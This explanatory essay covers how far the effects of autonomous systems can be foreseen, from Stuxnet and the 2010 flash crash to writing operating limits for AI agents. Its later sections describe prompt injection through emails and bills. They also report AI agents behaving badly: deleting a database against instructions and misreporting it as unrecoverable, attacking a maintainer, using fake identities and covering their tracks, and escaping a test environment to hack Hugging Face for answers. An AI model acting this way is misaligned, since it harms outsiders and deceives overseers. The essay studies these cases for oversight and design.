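Stuxnet's condition travelled with every copy and applied again on each new computer, so a mistake on one would have damaged one site without changing what happened at the others. A limit on area could not have worked this way. Software cannot reliably tell whether it is inside a particular building, and people carry laptops and memory sticks across the boundary when they go home. A single escape would also defeat the limit, because the escaped copy could make more copies outside. If 1,000 people and devices cross the boundary and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of carrying a copy out, the chance that none does is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about one in 23,000.

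The attackers had to know a great deal about the target to write such a condition. Symantec's *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* notes that every industrial controller is configured in its own way, so they would have needed to study the plant first. They did not need to know anything about the 100,000 computers the worm infected along the way. Such a detailed profile is possible only for an unusual target that changes little, whereas an ordinary office computer in Kyiv looks much like one in Copenhagen.

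The evidence for the physical effect is indirect. ISIS's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* says Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. More centrifuges broke than ISIS would have expected, but this model often broke anyway. Nobody has publicly confirmed similar damage elsewhere, and the oil company Chevron, which found Stuxnet on its network, said it had suffered none. Stuxnet's spread still forced thousands of owners to clean their computers and allowed anyone who found a copy to study it.

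### A sale limited to 9 per cent of trading

At 2:32 pm on 6 May 2010, an American fund company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Investors had been nervous all day about Greek debt, and the value of buy orders for the contract had fallen by 55 per cent since the morning.

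MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints a summary of the investigation by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The algorithm they blamed was set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the number traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. Lehalle (2013), in *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process*, says that such percentage targets are common and often set at 20 per cent. The rule makes sense if heavy trading means that many people want to buy.

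That afternoon, high volume often meant that the same contracts were changing hands repeatedly. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and try not to hold much for long, were among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts and began selling at 2:41. In four minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of all trading, while reducing their own holdings by about 2,000. All this trading counted towards the volume, so the selling program's quota rose and it sold faster, even though buyers had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

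Lehalle describes the loop as an idealized chain in which the fast traders also pass the risk back and forth between futures and shares. A simpler version is enough to show how the limit loosened. Let *s<sub>t</sub>* be the number of contracts the program sells in minute *t*, *b* the ordinary volume per minute, and *m* the number of times each contract it sells changes hands within the minute, counting the program's own sale. Then

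*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = 0.09 × (*b* + *m* × *s<sub>t</sub>*)

Suppose *b* is 10,000 contracts. In the first minute the program sells 9 per cent of that, or 900. If each of them changes hands five times, the volume rises to 14,500, and the next quota is 1,305.

| Minute | Contracts sold if each changes hands 5 times | Contracts sold if each changes hands 15 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,305 | 2,115 |
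| 3 | 1,487 | 3,755 |
| 4 | 1,569 | 5,970 |
| 5 | 1,606 | 8,959 |

With five changes of hands, the quota levels off at about 1,640. With 15, it grows until the program has nothing left to sell. The quota levels off when *m* is below about 11, where 0.09 × *m* equals 1, and keeps growing when *m* is above that. In both columns, the program stays within its 9 per cent limit every minute. A fixed cap of 900 contracts a minute would not have depended on what other traders did, and the sale would have taken about 83 minutes.

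The real program took about 20 minutes. It sold some 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next six minutes, at well over twice that pace. In an earlier sale, the same company had combined manual trading with programs that also took account of price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. The table does not reconstruct the crash, because volume also rose for reasons unrelated to the sale. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) found in *The Flash Crash* that trading per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

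By 2:45:13 the fast traders were mostly passing contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their morning level, and the price fell another 1.7 per cent in those few seconds. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered.

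The trouble had already spread to individual shares. Many firms' trading programs had a safety limit that paused them after a sharp price movement so that people could check what was happening. A pause protected the firm that used it, but when many firms paused together, hardly any buyers were left. The effect was similar when hundreds of stationary Waymo taxis blocked streets in San Francisco one night. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and were back near $40 a minute later. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

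### The dispute over the cause

The regulators concluded that a large automated sale in an already strained market had set off the crash. The exchange disagreed, saying in a reply quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010) that the 75,000 contracts were a legitimate hedge. It said they made up 1.3 per cent of the day's volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program ran. Waddell & Reed said that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*.

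*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) reports an objection from Nanex, a market data company, which found that the program made most of its sales after the price had reached its lowest point. The regulators' figures support this, since 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold at that point. This is a reason not to blame the whole sale for the fall in price, but the 35,000 contracts sold on the way down may still have contributed to it.

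The size of the fall is harder to explain. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimated how far a sale of this size should have moved the price. Conventional assumptions give a fall of 0.03 per cent, and their model gives 0.61 per cent. The actual fall was 5.12 per cent, about eight times their estimate and 170 times the conventional one. They suggest that the speed of the sale may have magnified its effect. A trader could therefore have foreseen the kind of effect, a lower price, and still have badly underestimated its size.

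Five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of "spoofing", or misleading other traders by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. It alleged that his orders had put nearly $200 million of selling pressure on the contract that afternoon and had contributed to the conditions behind the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. In a proposed settlement that the CFTC (2016) announced, he admitted the allegations, including that he had manipulated the price on the day of the crash. His admission in the settlement establishes what he did, but it is weak evidence of how the rest of the market responded.

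In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the complete millisecond-by-millisecond record of orders and found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no relationship to later price movements. They thought it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash, and said that no one, including him, could have foreseen such a result. They found the official explanation consistent with their data, but warned that researchers cannot rerun the day and have never seen the code of the other trading programs.

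Menkveld (2017) attributes the crash to a break in the links between markets. Normally, some traders buy where a large seller has pushed the price down and resell where it is higher, which connects the seller with buyers elsewhere. When that trade weakens, the seller has only the buyers in one market. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders made the crash worse by competing for the last buy orders, but did not cause it.

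These accounts disagree about what started the fall, but they all depend on how other traders responded. Even the case against Sarao does, because he intended to cancel his orders, so they could move the price only by influencing other traders. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to a nuclear power plant, whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect one another quickly. In such a system, an ordinary event may set off a crash.

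### Spread and reaction

NotPetya caused more harm as it spread, repeating the same action wherever a connection took it. Predicting its spread would require a map of those connections, including the ones between a company's computers and the ports or patients that depend on them. The flash crash grew because other people and programs changed their behaviour in response to the sale and to one another. Somebody trying to predict these reactions would need to know how everyone else will behave, and trading firms keep their programs secret. AI agents that deal with one another can also cause harm through such reactions.

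The same arithmetic applies to both. Suppose each event causes on average *R* further events of the same kind, such as infections or trades. If *R* is below 1, one initial event leads to a total of

1 + *R* + *R*<sup>2</sup> + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

events. The total is 2 when *R* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. At 1 or above it has no ceiling until the computers or the buyers run out. *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) cites a study which found that other trading had triggered 95 per cent of the trading at the peak of the crash. In this simple model, that would mean about 20 trades for every one that came from outside. A small error in estimating *R* hardly matters when it is near 0.5, but near 1 it can make the forecast wrong many times over. *R* also depends on the surroundings, so it can rise without any change to the program.

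The usual limits on actions give little protection once *R* is high. If each copy of a program may infect only three computers, the tenth round can still add 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, infections. A ten-minute limit would not have prevented the flash crash, because the steepest fall took less than five. Stuxnet's condition worked because it made most copies harmless to machinery, however far they spread.

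The law of war already treats spread as a special danger, since Article 51(4) prohibits means of attack whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. The standard example is a contagious disease, which continues to infect people after the attacker stops. NotPetya resembles such a disease fairly closely, and the White House called it "indiscriminate". But lawyers still disagree about when disabling a computer counts as an attack, and financial losses alone generally don't count as the civilian harm that these rules cover. Stuxnet is easier to defend under this rule because its sabotage was limited, even though it spread without limit.

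Reaction fits the rule less neatly, because the later harm comes through other people's decisions. But an attacker could not limit the effects just by disabling a single bank's payment system, since customers of other banks might be frightened enough to rush to withdraw their money.

The exchange's five-second pause in 2010 was a limit on effects, triggered by the fall in price regardless of who had caused it or whether they had kept to their own limits. Aldrich and colleagues were not sure that the pause caused the recovery, because shortly afterwards the data feed for share trades began to label late reports as delayed, which may have brought traders back. Regulators nevertheless soon introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares whose price had moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. An exchange can do this because all trading in a contract or share passes through systems that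 somebody can stop, which was not true of the networks that carried NotPetya.

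## Writing operating limits for an AI agent

The program that sold the futures in 2010 followed a single rule, to match 9 per cent of recent trading. An AI agent's owner instead describes a goal in ordinary language and the agent works out the steps as it goes, so the owner has to set limits without knowing what the steps will be.

### How an agent works

An agent combines a language model with tools, which are functions that fetch information, such as reading an email, or change something, such as making a bank transfer. A control program called the harness connects the two. In the process described in *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling agents, the harness sends the model the goal and a record of the steps so far. The model replies with the next tool to use, or ends the task. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model.

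Suppose the goal is to find out when a supplier's contract ends and put a reminder in the calendar. The model requests a search of the mailbox for the supplier's name, which returns 40 emails, one with the contract attached. The model requests the attachment, finds the end date of 31 March, and requests a calendar entry for 1 March. If nobody had attached the contract, the agent might have emailed the supplier to ask, which the owner may not have expected. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) treats this ability to revise later steps as the difference between an agent and a fixed automation script.

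Agents differ greatly in what their tools let them do. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) contrasts an airline's customer-service agent, which may only look up tickets or issue refunds, with general-purpose agents that edit files, run commands and use the internet. *OS Agents* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) surveys agents that operate a computer through its ordinary screen. These agents read a screenshot or a web page's code, then click and type, so they can use most programs that a person can.

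An owner can put a limit in the instructions ("spend no more than $100") or build it into the tools, so that the payment tool refuses anything over $100. An instruction works only if the model follows it, and *Agent Contracts* (2026) warns that agents may exceed budgets stated in their prompts. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) recommends enforcing important prohibitions, where feasible, in ways that don't depend on how the agent interprets them.

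If nobody has to approve the agent's later actions, starting it corresponds to activating a weapon.

### Translating the weapon limits

Cuneo and colleagues propose an Agent Operating Envelope much like the Red Cross's list of limits for weapons. The envelope sets out the actions an agent may take, the accounts, data, tools and counterparties it may deal with, how long its mandate lasts, what resources it may use, and when it must refer back to a person. Each weapon limit has a counterpart for agents, but the agent limits tend to give the owner less foresight.

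For an AI agent, limits on **targets** become limits on tasks and counterparties. Tasks are harder to define than military targets such as tanks, because the same words can cover very different actions. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, point out that "notify the customer" may mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or asking for approval. They also take a request to rebook a trip because a meeting has moved, and make it specific enough that software could check it. The agent may place a hold on a domestic fare in the same cabin if it costs at most $200 more, but it needs approval to buy the ticket or to change an international trip.

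A list of tools can define the operating limits of an agent whose only tool is a booking system. But a browser can submit almost any form on almost any website, and a shell, which runs typed commands, can write and run new programs. If an agent has either one, a list of its tools gives little information about what it may do. The owner can restrict the browser to approved sites, but if one of them is a marketplace or a forum, strangers still supply most of its content.

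It is also hard to find an action that is harmless by nature, as a tank is military by nature. Reading comes closest. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) rank twelve classes of action mainly by how hard they are to undo, starting with reading because it leaves nothing to undo. But they don't account for data theft and leaks. Reading on the open internet can leak data, because an agent that opens a web page sends the page's address to whoever runs the site, and the address can contain confidential text.

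**Area** becomes the set of systems the agent may enter, such as one mailbox or one folder. Software can enforce this limit better than troops can seal off a town, since a server can refuse every other connection. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore published official guidance on agents in January 2026. The guidance, by the regulator IMDA, suggests limiting agents' access to tools and external systems. But a message leaves the permitted system as soon as the agent sends it, and the owner's limit doesn't stop the recipient from forwarding it or acting on it.

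The Red Cross would go further with autonomous weapons and allow them only where no civilians are present. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a test environment with no connection to outsiders. An agent can do plenty of useful work there, such as analysing a fixed set of files, but it cannot negotiate, buy or book, because those tasks require dealing with other people.

**Duration** for an agent is the length of its session. *Agent Contracts* counts this among the limits that software can fully enforce, by checking the time before each action. As with a weapon, a short duration keeps the owner's information current. But the danger often continues after the session, because a contract, public post or piece of code remains, as a mine does after the soldiers who laid it leave.

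The mine treaties dealt with this by limiting how long a mine stayed dangerous. An owner can sometimes similarly limit how long an agent's actions have effect, for example by making every offer expire at five o'clock, but a time limit can't undo the disclosure of a secret.

A limit on **scale** becomes a cap on the number of actions or the amount of money spent. Actions are easy to count, but the harness can measure how much text the model has processed only after each call finishes, so, as *Agent Contracts* notes, a single large call can exceed a budget. A more serious problem is that an agent's actions vary widely in how much harm they can do. Each strike by a loitering munition uses one warhead, so the number of strikes gives some indication of the possible damage. But a thousand appointment reminders may do less harm than one message that accepts a bad contract. A spending cap is better,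 but an agent can promise far more than it pays, and the cap limits only payments.

Actions that are acceptable separately can also be unacceptable in combination. A company may let the same person draft one payment and approve another, but forbid anyone to do both for the same payment. Armesto and Kolb conclude that an envelope needs rules for whole sequences of actions as well as checks on each step. The problem is harder to see with several agents. Hsu and colleagues describe three agents that together do something none of them could do alone, with one retrieving data, another constructing a transaction and a third submitting it.

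### When text changes what the agent does

These difficulties all concern where the agent's effects go. The agent's surroundings can also change what it is trying to do, a difficulty with no real counterpart among simple weapons.

A false radar signal can send a Harpy to the wrong building, but no signal can change the type of target it looks for. What an AI agent reads can change what it tries to do, because the harness adds every email and web page the agent opens to the same record as the owner's goal, and the model chooses the next step from the whole record. Cuneo and colleagues give the example of a bank's assistant that helps customers with their bills. Malicious instructions in an electricity bill could lead it to expose account data or make a wrong payment.

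Filtering out all influence would make the agent useless, because a good agent should change its plan when it learns something. If a supplier writes that steel has gone up by 8 per cent, the agent should take that into account, but it should check a claim that the buyer's own policy requires accepting the increase. Both claims are ordinary sentences in an email, and only someone who knows the facts can tell which is true.

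An agent's goal is a weak basis for predicting its behavior, because it indicates only what the agent will probably do if nobody interferes. To judge what the agent might do if somebody does, the owner has to consider everything its tools permit. In the December 2025 draft from the Geneva talks, states are asked to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters. An agent can meet that standard for limits built into its tools, if it cannot edit them, but hardly for limits written only in its instructions.

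### One hour, one mailbox and 50 messages

Even a tight operating envelope can leave much of an agent's behavior unrestricted. Suppose a food company buys 100,000 glass jars a year at $2 each, and its purchasing manager tells an agent to get a better deal before the contract renews. The agent has one hour and can send up to 50 messages from the purchasing mailbox. The mail server delivers them only to the supplier, but nobody approves each message.

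| Limit | What the manager can foresee | What the manager cannot foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Task and counterparty | The agent will write only to the supplier, probably about price, quantity and delivery | What the supplier will ask for in return, and whether a person or another agent will answer |
| One mailbox | Which old emails the agent could quote, and that it cannot move money | Which emails it will quote, and who will receive them if the supplier forwards its messages |
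| One hour | When the agent will stop writing | When the supplier will act on what it wrote |
| 50 messages | The largest number of messages | What any one of them will commit the company to |

The manager can also guess the likely results fairly well, since anyone who has bought jars before would expect a small discount, a refusal, or a discount in exchange for a longer contract.

Suppose that after 58 minutes the agent offers to buy 300,000 jars over three years at $1.95 each and leaves the offer open until Friday. The session ends two minutes later, and the supplier accepts on Thursday. The agent has kept within all four limits, but if its offer binds the company, the company now owes $585,000 under a contract formed after the agent stopped running. The other 49 messages may all have been about the five cents off each jar, which is worth $5,000 a year.

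Whether the company is bound depends on local law, but surprise alone may not be a defence. An Ohio statute, reproduced by Trellis, allows an electronic agent and an individual to form a contract. Under UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a United Nations template for national legislation, nobody may deny that an automated system's action belongs to a party solely because the outcome was unexpected. A further article, printed in square brackets, protects a party that could not reasonably have expected the action, but only if the other side knew or should have known that the party did not expect it. An offer of $195 a jar might well qualify, because any supplier would notice the missing decimal point, but a three-year offer at $1.95 probably would not, because it looks like ordinary business.

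The manager could approve each message instead. At fifty messages an hour, the manager would have 72 seconds for each, including the time to read the supplier's reply. Hsu and colleagues would check the approval logs to see how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a message. If the reviewers approve by reflex, the agent counts as acting on its own, even if the settings require approval.

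### Counting paths and counting outcomes

Nobody can check every way the hour might go. If the agent has 20 possible choices at each of 50 steps, the number of paths is

20<sup>50</sup> = 2<sup>50</sup> × 10<sup>50</sup> ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>65</sup>

A computer that checked a billion paths a second would need about 10<sup>56</sup> seconds to check them all, and the universe is about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> seconds old. The estimate of 10<sup>56</sup> seconds is too low, because the agent can word each message in countless ways and the supplier's replies multiply the paths further.

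But the possible results can be foreseeable even when the number of paths is large. Chess allows far more games than this, yet every finished game is a win, a loss or a draw. Someone who bets $10 on a game knows, without analysing any moves, that they can lose at most $10.

The manager could try to arrange the negotiation in the same way. Suppose both companies agree in advance that no email is binding and that a deal exists only once the agent submits a form. The form accepts any whole-cent price from $1.80 to $2.00, payment after 30, 60 or 90 days, and a contract of one or two years. That allows 21 × 3 × 2 = 126 deals, plus no deal. The manager can review all 127 outcomes before starting the agent and strike out any that are unacceptable. The largest possible commitment is 200,000 jars at $2, or $400,000, whether the agent takes 50 steps or 5,000.

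Reducing the number of paths without restricting the outcomes achieves much less. An agent that can send one message, chosen from a list of 20, has only 20 paths, but if one of those messages is "we accept your terms", the company may be in as much trouble as before.

A tester can also count how often a kind of outcome occurs. Suppose the manager worries that the agent will reveal a rival supplier's quote. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 independent practice negotiations without a disclosure would support a disclosure rate below one in a thousand, even though they would cover practically none of the 10<sup>65</sup> paths. But a supplier who is trying to get the quote may behave differently from any in the practice runs.

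Grouping outcomes has two weaknesses. A group may contain results of very different sizes, as happens under the judges' test for kinds of damage, so the manager learns little from "a worse price" without a cap. The list may also be incomplete. The form produces a complete list of deals because the software rejects everything else. But the emails that accompany it can still insult the supplier, disclose a recipe or make a false claim about a competitor, and the manager knows only the kinds of trouble somebody has thought of.

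The twelve action classes from Hsu and colleagues are a reasonable start on such a list. They range from reading, through writing to internal records, to moving funds and creating further agents. The jar agent's messages would fall under external communication, which Hsu and colleagues rate as hard to reverse. This classification distinguishes a draft from a sent message, but not a question from a promise to spend $585,000, since both are emails to a supplier.

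### Formal definitions of an agent's limits

In 2026, several groups tried to define agents' limits precisely enough for software or auditors to check. Some definitions describe what the agent may do, and others describe the environment it will operate in.

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an "agent operational envelope" with five parts: the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, the safety properties that must always hold, the regulations that apply, and its degree of independence. Their example is an agent that looks for money laundering. It may flag suspicious activity, file two kinds of official report and escalate a case, but it may not approve loans or execute trades. It must never tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report about them. It has the second highest of four levels of independence,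 so it acts alone within its bounds and escalates when uncertain.

All five parts describe the agent's permissions and duties, but not the people who send it documents or how launderers will adapt once it starts catching them. A run complies if every step complies, so such an envelope would miss a payment that one agent both drafts and approves, unless somebody wrote a rule for the combination. Tuan and Sanyal propose a separate logical notation for rules that span several steps, such as one requiring that every transaction above $10,000 eventually be reported. They derive the envelope from a structured database of roles and regulations, and acknowledge that a regulation missing from the database leaves a gap in the envelope.

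*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) adapts the operational design domain from driverless cars to general AI systems. Khlaaf argues that a general model has too many uses for its risks to be evaluated without a defined envelope, and calls the task "intractable". Each intended use would need its own assessment, just as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. The proposed domain covers the field of application, the people involved, the components and interfaces through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and assets such as data and money.

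This mostly describes the surroundings, or at least the setting of use. For the jar agent, it would list commerce as the field, the supplier as an affected party and email as the interface. An assessor using the categories may notice risks that a list of permissions would not show, such as harm to people who never use the system. But the categories are a checklist for finding hazards, and knowing that a supplier will reply by email is not enough to predict what it will write.

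*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) defines the domain more strictly, as a certified set of states of the world, and every guarantee lapses outside that set. In its example, a robot in a hospital corridor may continue in poor light if it keeps below a set speed. This describes only the surroundings, which works for a corridor because a sensor can measure the light. Nobody has a comparable list of the states an inbox can be in. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) focuses more on what an owner controls. It describes an agent's "workplace" as the documents the agent draws on, the systems it acts on and the checks it must pass, much of which the owner has designed.

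An agent's permissions can also be set to shrink when its surroundings change. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, imagines a trading agent that its owner has tested and approved for a certain range of price swings and market liquidity. If the market becomes far more turbulent, the software cuts the agent's position limits, requires human approval or restricts it to recommendations, even though the agent itself has not changed. Orders queued under the old permissions no longer go through. A driverless car does something similar when heavy rain takes it outside its domain. Both depend on someone having chosen the right quantities to monitor, and some, such as a supplier's intentions, are harder to measure than price swings. Shajari accepts that a written requirement protects nobody if software cannot reliably observe or enforce it.

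The financial-services profiles from Hsu and colleagues cover both an agent's permissions and its surroundings. A working group at the non-profit MLCommons circulated them as a draft in September 2026. Each profile states that a particular agent works reliably within four boundaries: its level of autonomy, its operational design domain, the classes of action it may and may not take, and the controls around it. In one example, a coding agent may read code, run tests and propose changes to certain internal software, but may not merge or deploy them. The claim is valid for a month, or until someone materially changes the model, the tools or the controls.

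The operational design domain describes the agent's surroundings. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate use cases, from mortgage origination and insurance claims to procurement, where the jar agent would belong. Each use case divides further by the customers it serves, how sensitive the data are, the jurisdiction and how serious a failure would be. They call the list an open set and think that only its format can be standardized, because institutions will have to write the individual domains one at a time. The agent is supposed to recognize when a request falls outside its domain, and then stop, refuse or escalate. Recognizing this is easier when a market-research agent receives an instruction about margin calls than when a supplier's ordinary email leads a procurement agent towards a bad promise.

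They make an exception for platforms on which a company's staff build their own agents. On these platforms the domain is "open by construction" and the tools vary from session to session, so a single profile for the whole platform would be "too broad to bind anything". The platform instead gets a profile that states the most autonomy any agent can have, the classes of action the software makes unavailable and the data no session can reach. This profile does not state how well any agent will work.

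## What AI agents have done in open settings

In 2025 and 2026, companies and researchers let AI agents run a shop, edit a live database, send email and use the open internet, and some of them published what happened. The people who set the agents' limits could usually have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, but they almost never foresaw the particular event, and hardly any of them had an estimate of how often such harm would happen.

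### A shop and a database

In 2025 Anthropic put one of its Claude models in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom. Willison quotes the instructions in *Project Vend*. The agent was to make a profit by stocking products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The shop had room for about 30 of each product, and the agent was not to order far more than that. It could search the web, talk to customers through the company's chat system and set the prices.

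These limits restricted what the agent bought but not how low it set its prices. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), employees talked it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and the shop lost money over time. Reviewing the first trial, Anthropic noted that the agent quickly found suppliers for unusual requests but made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully.

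Any shopkeeper could have predicted that customers would ask for discounts, though not that they would want tungsten cubes. A till that blocked sales below cost would have prevented losses on every item, including the cubes. The agent's balance also limited its losses, as long as it could not promise more than it had, which it sometimes came close to doing. In the second phase of the trial, it was ready to agree to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures.

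Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, set a much plainer limit. In July 2025 he was building an app with an agent from Replit, a coding service, and had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). On the ninth day he found that it had deleted a live company database, according to Tom's Hardware. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software.

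Deleting data by mistake is one of the most familiar accidents in computing. Replit had prepared for it, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation offered a rollback that also reversed database changes. But the agent told Lemkin it could not undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it. Replit recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

Lemkin could have foreseen this kind of harm, because the agent's permissions allowed it to delete the database and the only safeguard was an instruction not to. He could not judge the size of the harm from the agent's report, which made a recoverable loss look permanent.

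### Volunteers who review code

Volunteers maintain much of the free software that companies rely on, and they check the changes that strangers propose. In February 2026, an agent proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Willison (2026) thinks the agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents. According to PC Gamer, Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, closed the proposal because the task was open only to human contributors.

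The agent then searched the internet for personal information about Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of feeling threatened by AI. Shambaugh reproduces parts of the post in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Some of the press coverage made things worse in a way that no limit on the first agent could have prevented: according to an interview in Actuarial Review, it attributed quotations to him that an AI system had made up.

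The agent's operator had apparently let it publish on the web without approval. The operator could therefore have foreseen that it might publish something false or hurtful, but hardly that it would attack a volunteer for rejecting its proposed change to a chart library. PC Gamer describes a "tidal wave" of AI-generated code reaching the matplotlib team, so the maintainers had presumably rejected many other proposals without such a reaction. But nobody seems to have counted the rejections, so the rate of such attacks can't be estimated from the one known case.

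Five months later, another agent put more serious pressure on a maintainer during a government test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running an exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network, which it repeated 122 times with seven models. The agents had open internet access to download tools, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It kept the agents on virtual machines, away from its other systems. It did not tell them to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well.

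In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

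The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged an unusual data transfer, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran.

AISI had expected the agents to use the internet for downloads, and says it did not anticipate the extent and severity of what they did. Yet it could have foreseen the general kind of harm, because days earlier OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, had disclosed that agents in one of its own security tests had broken into another company. AISI also admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The judgement may well have been right for those weaker models.

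The exercise does supply a denominator, and the results differ greatly by model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Even so, 21 per cent is a poor forecast of what Mythos 5 would do elsewhere. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. That mistake does not fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same exercise, with directions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings, or how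 far the agent treated the exercise as fiction.

By September, AISI was testing for the kind of behavior that had earlier come as a surprise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes exercises in which a language model simulated the outside world, so that no action could reach a real person. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's two earlier models, and AISI learned this before the model's public release. Many kinds of harm become foreseeable this way, because testers can look for a kind of harm deliberately once it has occurred.

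### A thousand agents of one owner

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model on ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit known software flaws. It had loosened the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, but had intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. According to *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get hidden answers to the test. They obtained several credentials and gained access to a limited set of internal datasets.

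OpenAI isolated its hacking test, so it had evidently foreseen that the hacking might reach real systems, but its staff had not allowed for agents working together. Muncaster (2026) reports that agents had found a way to leave one another messages as early as May. Staff opened a security incident on 5 July and erased the messages in their response, without knowing that a message board existed. By 8 July the agents had set up another one. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, later counted 1,206 supposedly isolated agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. More than 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

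An invented calculation shows why communication upsets a forecast based on single agents. Suppose testers have established, correctly, that an agent working alone has a chance of one in 1,000 of finding a way out. With 1,206 agents, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.999<sup>1206</sup> ≈ 0.70

If the agents cannot communicate, an average of about 1.2 will escape. If the first to succeed tells all the others and they all follow, the average is 0.70 × 1,206, or about 845. The error rate for a single agent is the same in both cases, but the expected number of escapes is about 700 times as high in the second.

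A message from another agent can also change what an agent is trying to do, in the same way an email from a supplier can. OpenAI named four patterns behind the incident, and one was that agents adopted goals from one another.

Outside experts disagree about how surprising the incident was. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that people had done it for years, but that models had become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems. Saxe still thought better planning could have limited the breach. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, called it "probably slightly reckless" to let the agent get so far. He also said the agent had done what OpenAI asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, replied in effect that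 breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

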